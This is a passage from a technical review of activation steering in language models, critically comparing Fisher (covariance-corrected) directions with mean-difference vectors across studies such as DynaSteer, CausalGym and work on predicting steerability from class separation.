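The missing normalisation matters more here than it would for a single direction, because clusters with smaller variances tend to have longer raw Fisher vectors. These vectors can dominate the sum, and a single α can't correct their relative lengths.

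In one published example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find an angle x for which the product of tan 53°, tan 81° and tan x equals their sum. It began approximating the tangents numerically, which led to about 45.8°. After the rollback, it used the fact that the product and the sum are equal when the three angles add up to 180°, and gave the correct answer, 46°.

### Results on mathematics and code

Wang and colleagues tested three models on three mathematics datasets and two programming datasets. They derived all the directions from mathematics problems, so the programming tests show whether the directions transfer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without steering and with DynaSteer.

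| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.6 → 82.9 | 69.2 → 74.8 | 40.0 → 47.5 | 65.2 → 67.7 | 50.3 → 54.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 80.1 → 81.4 | 47.8 → 52.4 | 27.5 → 35.0 | 47.6 → 54.3 | 50.5 → 54.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.5 → 94.4 | 84.0 → 86.2 | 65.0 → 72.5 | 79.9 → 81.7 | 61.9 → 65.6 |

In all 15 cases, DynaSteer scored higher than three other steering methods and a baseline that inserts the word "Wait" at uncertain points to prompt further reasoning. The margins were often small. On MATH500 with Qwen3-1.7B, the best of the other methods scored 72.8%.

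The largest gains came in an additional test with Qwen3-8B on questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy rose from 37.4% to 55.4% on HotpotQA and from 31.6% to 52.3% on 2WikiQA. The simplest competing method also gained 10 and 12 points on these datasets, so part of the improvement may come from something other than better reasoning, such as giving answers in a format that the scoring accepts.

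Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which trains a model's weights by comparing several of its answers to the same question, reached 84.6%, against 82.3% for DynaSteer under the same settings. GRPO needed about 160 GB of graphics memory and up to 15 hours of training, while the DynaSteer experiments ran on a single 80 GB card. DynaSteer still requires training the probes and completing ten solutions from every labelled state, although Wang and colleagues call it training-free.

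### How much of the gain comes from the Fisher direction?

The most relevant evidence for the Fisher direction is an ablation on Qwen3-1.7B, which changes one component of the system at a time. Replacing the Fisher direction with the mean difference lowered accuracy on all five datasets. The next table shows the accuracies as numbers of solved problems instead of percentages.

| Dataset | Problems | Unsteered | Mean difference | Fisher direction |
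|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,050 | 1,075 | 1,093 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 346 | 363 | 374 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 107 | 108 | 111 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 190 | 200 | 206 |
| Total | 2,401 | 1,709 | 1,763 | 1,803 |

The fall on AMC23 from 47.5% to 42.5% is only two problems, and the fall on MATH500 from 74.8% to 72.6% is 11. In total, the full system solved 94 more problems than the unsteered model, and the version with the mean difference solved 54 more, so more than half of the gain doesn't depend on the Fisher direction. Some of it may not depend on steering, since the rollback gives the model a second attempt at its most uncertain sentences. Testing a version that rewrites those sentences without steering would measure this.

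Wang and colleagues give one percentage for each result, without confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. The random error in a comparison depends on how many problems only one of the two versions solves. At the usual 5% level, a gap of 11 problems on MATH500 would be significant only if there were about 30 such problems or fewer, which seems unlikely when steering makes the model rewrite parts of its solutions. The total gap of 40 would be significant with up to about 400 such problems, so the pooled result is more convincing than the result on any single dataset.

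Wang and colleagues probably compared values of M and α on the test problems themselves, because their tests of both settings peaked at 74.8%, the same as the reported MATH500 result. If so, the settings suit the Fisher version better than the versions they compared it with. They also tried a direction chosen for its large variance, without using the labels. Steering with it solved 10 more problems than steering with the mean difference, which is hard to explain if a direction steers well because it separates the classes.

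The ablation also changes several things at once. DynaSteer uses the Fisher direction both to compute the gate's scores and to push the states, so replacing it changes which states are pushed and in which direction. It also changes the length of the push, because the raw δ and the raw Σ_W⁻¹δ have different units. Unless the researchers chose a new α for the mean difference, that version may have used an unsuitable strength.

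Raising α from 3 to 5 left accuracy on MATH500 at 74.8%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the Fisher direction avoids damaging other features. It could equally mean that the raw vectors are short and even α = 5 gives a small push. Expressing the push as a fraction of the state's length would show which explanation is right.

Removing the entropy check, so that DynaSteer could steer every early sentence, hardly changed accuracy, which rose slightly on MATH500 and MBPP+ and fell slightly on the other three datasets. But the number of extra tokens on MATH500 more than doubled, from 107 to 233, so the check mainly saves computation. The small effect on accuracy fits the idea that the Fisher gate protects good reasoning, but Wang and colleagues suggest instead that steering has little effect on sentences the model generates with high confidence.

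One could separate the direction's effect as a gate from its effect as a push by testing all four combinations of δ and w in those roles, tuning the strength separately for each. Gating with w and pushing along δ would be the most informative combination. If it matched the full system, the benefit would come from better decisions about when to intervene, and the Fisher direction would have shown no advantage as a push.

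## Comparisons of the Fisher direction with the mean difference

The DynaSteer ablation changed the direction, the gate and the length of the push together. Sadeghi and Becker isolated the direction by using no gate in their main runs, giving every direction length 1 and comparing steering effects at an equal side effect. They tested 13 members of the ridge family and the mean difference, so their results also show where between the Fisher direction and the mean difference probing and steering each work best.

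### A design with a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker recorded hidden states slightly before the middle of instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness they used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with true and false answers. For sentiment they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They computed δ and Σ_W from about half of each dataset (2,944 answers and 1,000 reviews) and tested the directions on the rest. Because each of these halves had fewer texts than the hidden states have dimensions, the experiment compares δ with regularised estimates of the Fisher direction.

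Each direction was tested both as a probe, scored by its AUROC on held-out texts, and as a steering vector. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

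They measured the side effect on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences as

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the model's next-token distributions after a sentence without and with the push, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They ran each direction at six strengths. For small pushes K grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolated the steering effect linearly in √K and read it off at the same K for every direction. This common budget was the K that δ produced when the push was a tenth of the hidden state's length, or a hundredth in Gemma, whose states are much longer.

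The budgets ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a side effect of that size shifts at most about 2.5 to 4% of the next-token probability on average, so the steering was mild. Equal K on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee equal disruption on the task.

Sadeghi and Becker set their hypotheses and the criteria for passing them before running the experiments. They predicted that steering would peak at least as close to δ as probing does. Because neighbouring directions often perform almost equally well, they compared plateaus (all directions within one standard error of the best). They also tested whether an intermediate direction could steer clearly better than δ. This hypothesis passed only if the λ that steered best on one half of the held-out data beat δ by at least 10% on the other half and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. They had another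 hypothesis about transfer between models.

### Where probing and steering peaked

The table lists the plateaus and two steering effects, each divided by the effect of δ. "Chosen λ" is the value selected on the first half of the held-out data and tested on the second half.

| Concept | Model | Probing plateau | Steering plateau | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 |
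| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 |

Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six cases, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. Steering peaked between 10τ and 316τ, and the plateaus for probing and steering did not overlap in any case. The best direction for probing was therefore not the best for steering for either concept in any of the three models.

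How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64% of the effect of δ, and no direction clearly beat δ. The largest gain, 9.6% in Qwen, was just below the 10% threshold. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as δ, and the chosen intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better.

Gemma's mean difference barely separates the classes, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. But adding it raised the truthfulness margin by 0.56 nats, which multiplies the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one by about 1.75. So a direction can steer a model even when it is almost useless as a probe. These effects are average changes in likelihood, so they don't show how often a model would switch to the true answer.

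Sadeghi and Becker also tested a third concept, "unknown", on 4,000 factual questions to which the models could reply "I don't know". On wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when sampled again, steering along δ raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. Only Llama showed a clear advantage for δ, so the large gap for truthfulness doesn't extend to every concept.

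### Why the best probe was often a weak push

Most of these results follow from the linear prediction mentioned earlier, in which only the component of the push along δ affects behaviour. The steering effect relative to that of δ is then

(a_λ / a_δ) × cos(w_λ, δ),

where a_λ and a_δ are the strengths at which the two directions use up the side-effect budget. Near λ = τ, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46. The regularised direction disturbed neutral text less than δ did, but that allowed it to push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which wasn't enough to compensate.

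The formula also explains how an intermediate direction can have a larger effect than δ even if only the component along δ matters. A mild correction removes some high-variance components that disturb neutral text but hardly reduces the cosine with δ, so steering can be stronger within the same budget. In Qwen at λ = 100τ, the formula predicts a truthfulness effect 1.11 times that of δ, and the measured value was 1.12.

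The prediction was too low for sentiment. At λ = 100τ it was 1.12 for Llama and 1.19 for Qwen, while the measured values were 1.29 and 1.51, so the component perpendicular to δ must also have helped. The prediction was also too low for Gemma throughout. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large part of Gemma's δ that neither separates the classes nor steers, but lowers every cosine with δ.

### Do the results survive changes to the setup?

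In the main sentiment experiment, the probe texts contained up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the added phrase. The directions therefore came from different texts and a different token position than the states they were used to steer. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison with the steering prompts as probe texts. For truthfulness, they used one question-and-answer template for both probing and steering, and dropped an instruction from the steering prompt.

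Steering still peaked closer to δ than probing did in all six cases. But the advantage of the intermediate sentiment direction vanished in Llama and Gemma, where the ratios fell to 1.03 and 0.99, and shrank from 1.56 to 1.31 in Qwen. At λ = τ, the sentiment effect fell to 22–54% of δ's effect, similar to the truthfulness results. This control also shortened the texts used to estimate the directions, so matching the texts may not explain the whole change.

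Gemma's truthfulness result went the other way. With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ had 1.30 times the effect of δ, and the chosen direction had 1.87 times. But the effect of δ had dropped from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. The effect of the direction at λ = τ had also dropped, from 0.36 to about 0.25 nats, so its high ratio mostly reflects a weaker δ.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the original comparison at ten depths per model, with six directions instead of fourteen. Steering peaked closer to δ than to the Fisher direction in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where δ didn't steer at all. An intermediate direction steered sentiment better than δ at every layer where δ worked, but these runs used the unmatched texts, so they don't answer the objection above to the sentiment gain.

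For truthfulness, the result depended on the layer. At layer 20 of Qwen, the direction at 10τ raised the margin by 0.30 nats, compared with 0.13 for δ. At layer 14, δ raised it by 0.60 nats, although the two layers have different side-effect budgets. In the last layers tested in Gemma, the intermediate direction chosen on one half of the data moved the margin the wrong way on the other half. Intermediate directions gained most where δ was already a poor choice, and moving to a middle layer might help more than correcting δ.

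They also tried rotating the hidden state towards each direction instead of adding the direction to it. Rotation reached the side-effect budget in only four of the six cases. In all four, the best direction for steering was again closer to δ than the best direction for probing. Intermediate directions beat δ by 73% for truthfulness in Llama and by 40% in Qwen. Those gains are hard to interpret because a gate controlled the rotation. In these two models, near the best directions, the gate opened two to ten times as wide on task texts as on neutral sentences. The intermediate directions therefore pushed the hidden state further on the task for the same measured side effect.

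Changing the budget mattered less. With K at a quarter to four times its original value, the best steering direction still had a λ of at least 3τ in every case. For these models and concepts, there is strong evidence that steering works best with more regularisation than probing does, but much weaker evidence that an intermediate direction beats δ.

### Transfer between models

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another with linear maps fitted on neutral text. If M maps hidden states of model A to those of model B, a steering vector δ in A becomes Mδ in B. A probe scores states instead of moving them, so transferring it from A to B requires the transpose of a map from B to A.

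Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the target's steering effect, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of 12 comparisons. The two percentages measure different things, and AUROC changes little near its ceiling of 1. When AUROC was converted to the distance between the class means in standard deviations, the probe's share was larger in only 9 of the 12. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive under the preset categories.

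When the researchers transferred Gemma's δ to Llama and Qwen as a push, it steered them with 62 to 81% of the strength of their own mean differences. It had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one, when they used the wrong formula and transferred it as a probe.

### CausalGym and the near failure of the Fisher direction

The Fisher direction did much worse in an earlier benchmark, *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024). *CausalGym* tested ways of finding directions for 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data. A typical task pairs "The author near the senators" with "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "is" and "are" respectively.

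Their intervention was a swap, with no adjustable strength. For a unit vector u, a base state h_b and the state h_s from the paired sentence, it replaces h_b by

h_b + (uᵀh_s − uᵀh_b)u.

The intervention replaces the state's coordinate along u with the one from the other sentence and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The log odds-ratio measures how far this moves the prediction from the base sentence's continuation toward the other sentence's, with zero meaning no effect. For each method, the researchers took the value at the best token position in every layer and averaged over layers and tasks.

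| Model | Fisher direction | Mean difference | Logistic probe | Trained direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.11 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 3.94 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-31M | 0.08 | 1.80 | 2.22 | 5.82 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.11 | 2.12 | 2.70 | 7.60 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.27 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 9.95 | 0.01 |

In Pythia-6.9B, a log odds-ratio of 2.91 means that the odds of the other continuation are multiplied by about 18, while 0.27 means they are multiplied by only 1.3. The trained direction comes from distributed alignment search, which has an advantage over the other methods because it optimises u directly to make the swap change the output. When the researchers replaced the correct continuations with unrelated words such as "dog" and "give", the trained direction could often make the model produce those too. Subtracting performance on this control task reduced the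 trained direction's score in Pythia-6.9B from 9.95 to 2.48, below the mean difference's 2.85. The Fisher direction still scored only 0.34.

A shortage of examples may explain some of the Fisher direction's poor results, but it doesn't seem enough to explain the result on Pythia-14M. The training set had 400 examples, made from 200 sentence pairs by using each pair in both directions. Arora and colleagues give the Fisher formula without a ridge term, and 400 examples are too few to give an invertible Σ_W for Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, or for the larger models. Pythia-14M has only 128 dimensions. With 400 independent Gaussian examples, the estimated direction would keep about 68% of J_max on average, but the Fisher direction scored 0.11, compared with 1.04 for the mean difference.

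So the number of examples alone probably doesn't explain the failure. It could still contribute, even in the smallest model, because the sentences come from templates. The state at an early word depends only on that word and the ones before it, and the templates may produce only a few different openings. Many of the 400 states at that word could then be identical, which would make Σ_W singular or nearly singular.

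The swap itself suggests a better explanation, though this too is an inference and not a finding of the benchmark. On average, the swap moves a state by (uᵀδ)u. If r is again the gradient of the log-odds, the effect is approximately

(rᵀu)(uᵀδ).

Steering with the mean difference δ has an effect of rᵀδ, where r is the direction later layers respond to. How the effect of the Fisher direction w compares with this depends on r. If later layers respond along δ, the Fisher direction has only cos²(w, δ) times the effect of the mean difference, because it moves the state less and much of that movement is in an irrelevant direction. In the worked example with δ = (2, 1), this is 31%. In Pythia-14M and Pythia-6.9B, the Fisher direction had 9 to 11% of the effect of the mean difference, which would require a cosine of only about 0.3.

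Small movement along a low-variance direction therefore explains only part of the poor result. If later layers responded along w instead, the swap along w would also have an effect of rᵀδ, even though it moves the state less. The result suggests that the Pythia models were not especially sensitive to the directions that the covariance correction emphasised.

The swap also makes the Fisher direction look worse than additive steering would. With a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as hard, as in the experiments by Sadeghi and Becker, the formula for additive steering predicts about 42% of the effect of δ, compared with 9% for the swap. CausalGym is good evidence against swapping along an unregularised Fisher direction, but weaker evidence against pushing along a regularised one.

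The tuning of the logistic probes fits this view. In Pythia-14M, the log odds-ratio rose from 0.85 without a penalty on the weights to 1.18 with a moderate penalty, then fell to 1.05 with a very strong one. Arora and colleagues leave open why the penalty helps. With balanced classes, a strong enough penalty turns the logistic direction towards δ, so 1.05 should be close to the value for the mean difference, which was 1.04 on the test set. An intermediate direction steered best, as with the ridge family.

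### System and user instructions in conflict

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt, which a developer writes, and a user message that contradicted it, for example by asking for plain prose instead of JSON. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only about 10% of these conflicts. The researchers looked for a direction in its hidden states that would predict which instruction it followed, then tried to change the outcome.

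Their "IID mass-mean" direction is the covariance-corrected mean difference, Σ_W⁻¹δ, with a ridge term of 0.000001. It predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.97, compared with 0.81 for the plain mean difference and 0.92 for logistic regression. Predicting from only the type of conflict and prompt style gave 0.80. The average absolute cosine between the corrected and plain mean differences was 0.022, so they were almost perpendicular.

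Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four types of conflict and generated 768 responses per setting. They excluded broken text from the score because it can pass a simple check without being a real answer. In one setting, 98% of the responses were repetition loops. Without steering, 13.2% of genuine responses followed the system prompt. The corrected direction separated the outcomes best at layer 12, but steering along it raised the share that followed the system prompt only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four logistic probes, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 53.0% at the best strength.

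The averaged probes weren't chosen for how well they separate all the conflicts together. At a lower strength, the separate probes reached 11 to 26%, compared with 39.5% for their average. One possible interpretation is that averaging cancels what is specific to each type of conflict and keeps what the types share. Even the average had almost no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and side.

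This is a counterexample to the idea that better separation means better steering, but it doesn't fairly test a well-regularised Fisher direction. Sadeghi and Becker found that τ was about 0.01 in the same model, at a nearby layer and on other texts. If τ is similar here, the ridge term is only about 0.0001τ, a tenth of the smallest value they tested. In their experiments, directions computed with ridge terms below about 0.1τ hardly affected truthfulness. If the covariance came from 5,000 examples, the number Balp-Straffon and colleagues used for logistic regression, estimation error could also be large in a 4,096-dimensional model.

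The steering comparison shows that a direction can separate the classes very well and still fail to steer the model. It didn't include the plain mean difference, so it doesn't show whether that would have worked.

### The mean difference against classifier directions

A theorem sometimes serves as an argument for the mean difference. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that for contrastive pairs, the constant vector v that minimises the average of

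‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

is the mean of the differences. This is the familiar fact that an average minimises squared error, and it would still hold if one measured the error in Mahalanobis length. The theorem makes δ the best constant shift for turning negative states into their positive partners. It doesn't involve the later layers, so it can't show that δ changes behaviour most.

Im and Li compared δ with the weight vector of a trained classifier on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, δ worked better for all seven, both for strengthening and for weakening the behaviour. For self-awareness, it brought the average probability of the target answer to 65%, compared with 40% for the classifier direction. But Im and Li scaled the classifier vector to the standard deviation of the states along it, which made it much shorter than δ, and they multiplied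 both vectors by at most 3. Some of the gap may therefore come from weaker steering with the classifier vector.

The classifier did best on three of the seven behaviours when the model wrote free-form answers. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the difference between positive and negative steering was 7.6 points on a ten-point scale with the classifier and 2.3 with δ. So the claim that the mean difference is best overall is too strong, even for these experiments. The experiments didn't include a Fisher direction, and a logistic classifier only approximates one under the Gaussian assumptions, so the results are indirect evidence about the covariance correction.

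Im and Li also looked separately at questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the target answer. Adding δ lowered the probability of that answer by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the shorter classifier vector raised it by 1 to 12. A steering vector that helps states on the wrong side can do considerable harm to those already on the right side, which a gate is meant to prevent.

### How DynaSteer's result can still be right

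DynaSteer's higher accuracy with the Fisher direction looks inconsistent with most of these results, but several differences could explain it. The most important is probably the gate, since a direction that works better as a probe can improve accuracy by leaving good reasoning unsteered, even if it works less well for steering.

In their "unknown" experiment, Sadeghi and Becker similarly used a regularised Fisher probe to decide which questions to steer and δ to steer them. They compared this with steering every question along δ, at a strength that lost the same share of correct answers. The gated version produced more new "I don't know" replies on uncertain errors in all three models: 29 against 25 percentage points in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma. Qwen and Gemma each lost only four correct answers, so the exact margins are uncertain. A gate based on the model's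 uncertainty about its first answer token did about as well overall, but better in Llama and worse in Qwen.

DynaSteer also intervenes at a different site, single attention heads, where Σ_W is easier to estimate and the correction is less likely to amplify chance errors. A covariance-corrected direction may therefore steer well in a head even if it steers poorly in the residual stream.

DynaSteer also regularises its covariance, and its Fisher direction may be closer to the best steering direction than to the best probe. In its printed formula, a weight of 0.1 on the identity matrix is equivalent to a ridge term of 0.11. If the average variance τ in a head were 0.01, this term would be 11τ, within the range where Sadeghi and Becker found the strongest steering. If the code uses τI instead, the same weight gives 0.11τ, where they found truthfulness steering to be very weak. These numbers are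 only illustrations, since the actual variances and weights aren't known, but they show that directions called "Fisher directions" can steer very differently.

The tasks may matter too. DynaSteer measures whether a model solves a problem after many steps of reasoning, while Sadeghi and Becker measured small changes in the likelihood of given answers or words. Their results varied between truthfulness and sentiment, so there is little reason to expect the same best λ for mathematics.

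DynaSteer's result would conflict with theirs only if the direction that separated the classes best had also been the best push at an equal side effect, and DynaSteer tested only one regularised direction against δ. A further test could keep its gate fixed, normalise the pushes and vary λ from 0.1τ to 1,000τ, measuring both the number of problems solved and the effect on neutral text.

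## Using class separation to predict whether steering will work

Comparing steering directions requires running the model many times at several strengths. Measuring how well two contrastive sets separate requires only the hidden states already recorded to compute δ, so it would save a lot of work if separation predicted which behaviours can be steered. Braun and colleagues found that it does to some extent, as did Braun in the later thesis. Both studies steered only along the mean difference.

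### The discriminability index

Braun measures separation with the discriminability index d′, which comes from signal detection theory in psychology. Along a direction v it is

d′(v) = |vᵀδ| / √(½(vᵀΣ₊v + vᵀΣ₋v)),

the gap between the projected means in units of the typical standard deviation within a class. Contrastive pairs give two sets of equal size, so the average of Σ₊ and Σ₋ is Σ_W and

d′(v)² = J(v).

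If the scores are Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2). Braun prefers d′ because it keeps rising after the two sets stop overlapping, whereas AUROC has a maximum of 1 and already reaches 0.998 when d′ is 4.

d′ is largest along the Fisher direction, where it equals √J_max. In the worked example with δ = (2, 1), d′ is 1.24 along the mean difference and 2.24 along the Fisher direction. The choice of direction can also change which behaviour has the higher d′. Suppose a second behaviour has the same Σ_W but δ = (4, 0). Its d′ is 2 along both directions, so its classes are better separated than the first behaviour's along the mean difference but worse separated along the Fisher direction. Anyone claiming that separation predicts steering therefore has to specify the direction along which they measured separation.

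### Thirty-six behaviours in one model

Braun and colleagues used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour or attitude, such as corrigibility or belief in average utilitarianism. For each dataset they computed δ from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and added it at strength α = 1 on 500 test questions. The steering effect on a question is the change in the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour, relative to the answer that doesn't. A question is anti-steerable if this change is negative.

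With the standard prompts, which end in an answer letter or word, the steering effect averaged 2.74 on the six most steerable datasets, and 17.5% of questions were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect. On the least steerable datasets, the effect averaged 0.29, and 48.3% of questions were anti-steerable.

To measure separation, they projected 500 positive and 500 negative training states per dataset onto δ. The states for neutral corrigibility, an easily steered behaviour, formed two distinct groups, while those for average utilitarianism overlapped heavily. Braun reports that d′ along δ correlated significantly with three measures of success: the average effect, the share of anti-steerable questions, and a ranking based on how steeply the log-odds rose over seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. These are Spearman correlations, which compare the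 rankings of the datasets.

Part of the link between d′ and the average effect may come from the length of δ. Both studies add δ without rescaling it, so a longer δ pushes harder. It also raises d′, which along δ is ‖δ‖ divided by the standard deviation in that direction. In the most steerable datasets, the difference within a single pair was typically about twice as long as δ, compared with more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. These differences had broadly similar lengths across datasets, so δ was probably two to three times as long in the most steerable group as in the least. That can't explain all of the ninefold gap in the average effect, but rescaling δ to a common length would show how much of the gap remains.

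The share of anti-steerable questions is less open to this objection, because for small pushes the sign of the effect doesn't depend on length. According to Braun's thesis, a constant shift can carry most negative states across the class boundary if the classes are well separated, but fails for many of them if the classes overlap. This could explain weak effects but not reversed ones, because adding δ raises every state's score along δ by the same amount. If the answer still moves the wrong way, the later layers must respond differently on that question, and d′ doesn't measure that response.

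### Agreement between pairs

Directional agreement is a competing predictor that uses the pairing of the texts. For each pair i, one computes the difference Δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, and the agreement is the average cosine similarity between these differences and their mean:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(Δᵢ, δ).

The agreement differs from d′ in two ways. Variation that both members of a pair share, such as the topic of the question, cancels in Δᵢ but still widens the classes and lowers d′. Variation perpendicular to δ lowers the agreement but has no effect on d′ along δ. If every pair differed by exactly 1 unit in the same direction while topics varied along that direction with a standard deviation of 5, the agreement would be perfect but d′ would be only 0.2.

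Braun and colleagues found that average agreement fell steadily from 0.48 in the six most steerable datasets to 0.19 in the six least steerable. The table gives the correlations across all 36 datasets.

| Directional agreement compared with | Spearman correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average steering effect | 0.76 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share of anti-steerable questions | −0.78 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| d′ along the mean difference | 0.71 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

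These correlations are strong, but with 36 datasets, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.76 is roughly 0.55 to 0.88. The real uncertainty is larger because the datasets aren't independent. For example, five concern self-awareness, and three concern coordination with other AI systems or copies of the model.

The results don't establish which predictor is better. If d′ predicted the average effect only because it tends to rise with agreement, its expected correlation with the effect would still be about 0.71 × 0.76 = 0.54, and with 36 datasets any correlation above about 0.33 is significant. A significant correlation for d′ is therefore no evidence that it adds information once the agreement is known. Even a direct comparison would have little power, because the correlation of 0.76 for agreement would differ significantly from the correlation for d′ only if that were below about 0.6.

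Agreement does have a second use, because it indicates how many pairs a stable δ requires. If the differences have similar lengths, the cosine between a δ estimated from n pairs and the true one is about

1 / √(1 + (1 − a²)/(a²n)),

where a is the agreement. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 31 pairs at a = 0.48 and about 250 at a = 0.19. This roughly fits Braun's finding that 150 pairs were enough for most of the datasets.

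### Agreement depends on the prompts

Agreement can be low even when the model has a consistent direction for the behaviour. With the standard prompts, the answer letter also contributes to each difference. If the letters are balanced, this contribution changes sign from pair to pair, so it cancels in δ but remains in each Δᵢ and lowers its cosine with δ. If nothing else varied, an agreement of 0.19 would mean that the letter part of each difference was about five times as long as the behaviour part. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already found that spurious biases can contribute substantially to how well steering works on a given input. Braun treats a bias towards particular answer tokens as one case of directional disagreement.

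High agreement can be equally misleading. Braun also built vectors from prompts that begin with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and leave out the answer. Every pair in a dataset then contains the same two instructions, so the differences agree closely. In a test with small subsets of pairs from the dataset ranked 34th of 36 in steerability, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.19 with the standard prompts to 0.99 with instructions. But steering hardly became more reliable. Across all datasets, 29.2% of questions were anti-steerable with the instruction vectors, compared with 33.2% for the standard ones, and the average effect fell from 1.30 to 0.91. For the least steerable datasets, the anti-steerable share was still 43.1%.

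So agreement may help rank behaviours when the prompt format is fixed, but it's a poor way to choose between formats. The same should be true of d′, since a constant trace of the instruction also separates the classes.

### Separation along other directions

Braun repeated the measurement along the Fisher direction, which the thesis calls the first LDA component, and along the weight vector of a logistic regression. Braun fitted each direction to separate 500 positive and 500 negative states, then projected those same states onto it.

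The d′ values along the logistic direction correlated significantly with those along the mean difference and those along the Fisher direction, but the latter two did not correlate significantly with each other. The thesis nevertheless concludes that separation predicts reliable steering "regardless of the specific linear projection used to measure it", which seems too strong. Its evidence for the Fisher direction consists of example distributions and the correlations among the three d′ values, which don't test whether Fisher separation predicts steering. In the plots across all datasets, separation along the mean difference declines as the datasets become harder to steer. Separation along the Fisher direction changes little over the first three quarters of the ranking, and the classes overlap only in the nine least steerable datasets.

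Overfitting makes the Fisher values especially hard to interpret, because 1,000 states are too few for 4,096 dimensions. An unregularised fit would separate the two classes perfectly, so the overlap in the last nine datasets suggests that the software used a pseudo-inverse or some shrinkage instead of the plain formula in the thesis. That choice would partly determine how well each dataset separates. A weak correlation between the Fisher and mean-difference values could reflect a real difference in geometry or just estimation error.

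The mean difference is not immune either. Suppose that the two classes have the same distribution, with n independent Gaussian states each. The estimated δ is then pure noise, but the training states still separate along it, with

d′ ≈ √(2D/n), where D = tr(Σ_W)² / tr(Σ_W²).

D is the effective number of dimensions over which the states vary. If the variance is the same in every direction, D is 4,096, and 500 states per class would give a d′ of about 4 even if the classes did not really differ. If a few directions account for most of the variance and D is 100, this chance d′ is 0.6. Pairing the texts usually lowers it further because the two members of a pair share some of their noise.

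### Easy to read, hard to change

A correlation across datasets doesn't show that the Fisher direction steers better, because both studies vary the behaviour and keep the steering method the same. Choosing between δ and w means changing the direction for a single behaviour, and a different projection can raise d′ without changing anything in the model. The comparisons at equal side effects test that choice directly, and they mostly favour directions that are closer to δ than the best probe is.

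Braun states that the results show correlation, not causation. A coherent linear representation of the behaviour may produce both good separation and reliable steering, in which case improving the separation score would not improve steering. Testing this would require training a model to represent the behaviour differently.

Class separation and the stability of a direction do not always predict whether steering will work. In the subset test with standard prompts, the dataset ranked 32nd in steerability had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, the same as the top-ranked dataset, so a stable direction was not enough for high steerability. In the experiments with conflicting instructions, near-perfect separation produced almost no steering, but Gemma's mean difference steered truthfulness well with a d′ of only about 0.36.

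The data for all 36 correlations come from one 2023 model, one layer and multiple-choice questions, so it's unclear how far the pattern extends. *Steering off Course* tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that their effectiveness varied substantially. A d′ threshold calibrated on one model is therefore unlikely to work for another.

### Using the measurement in practice

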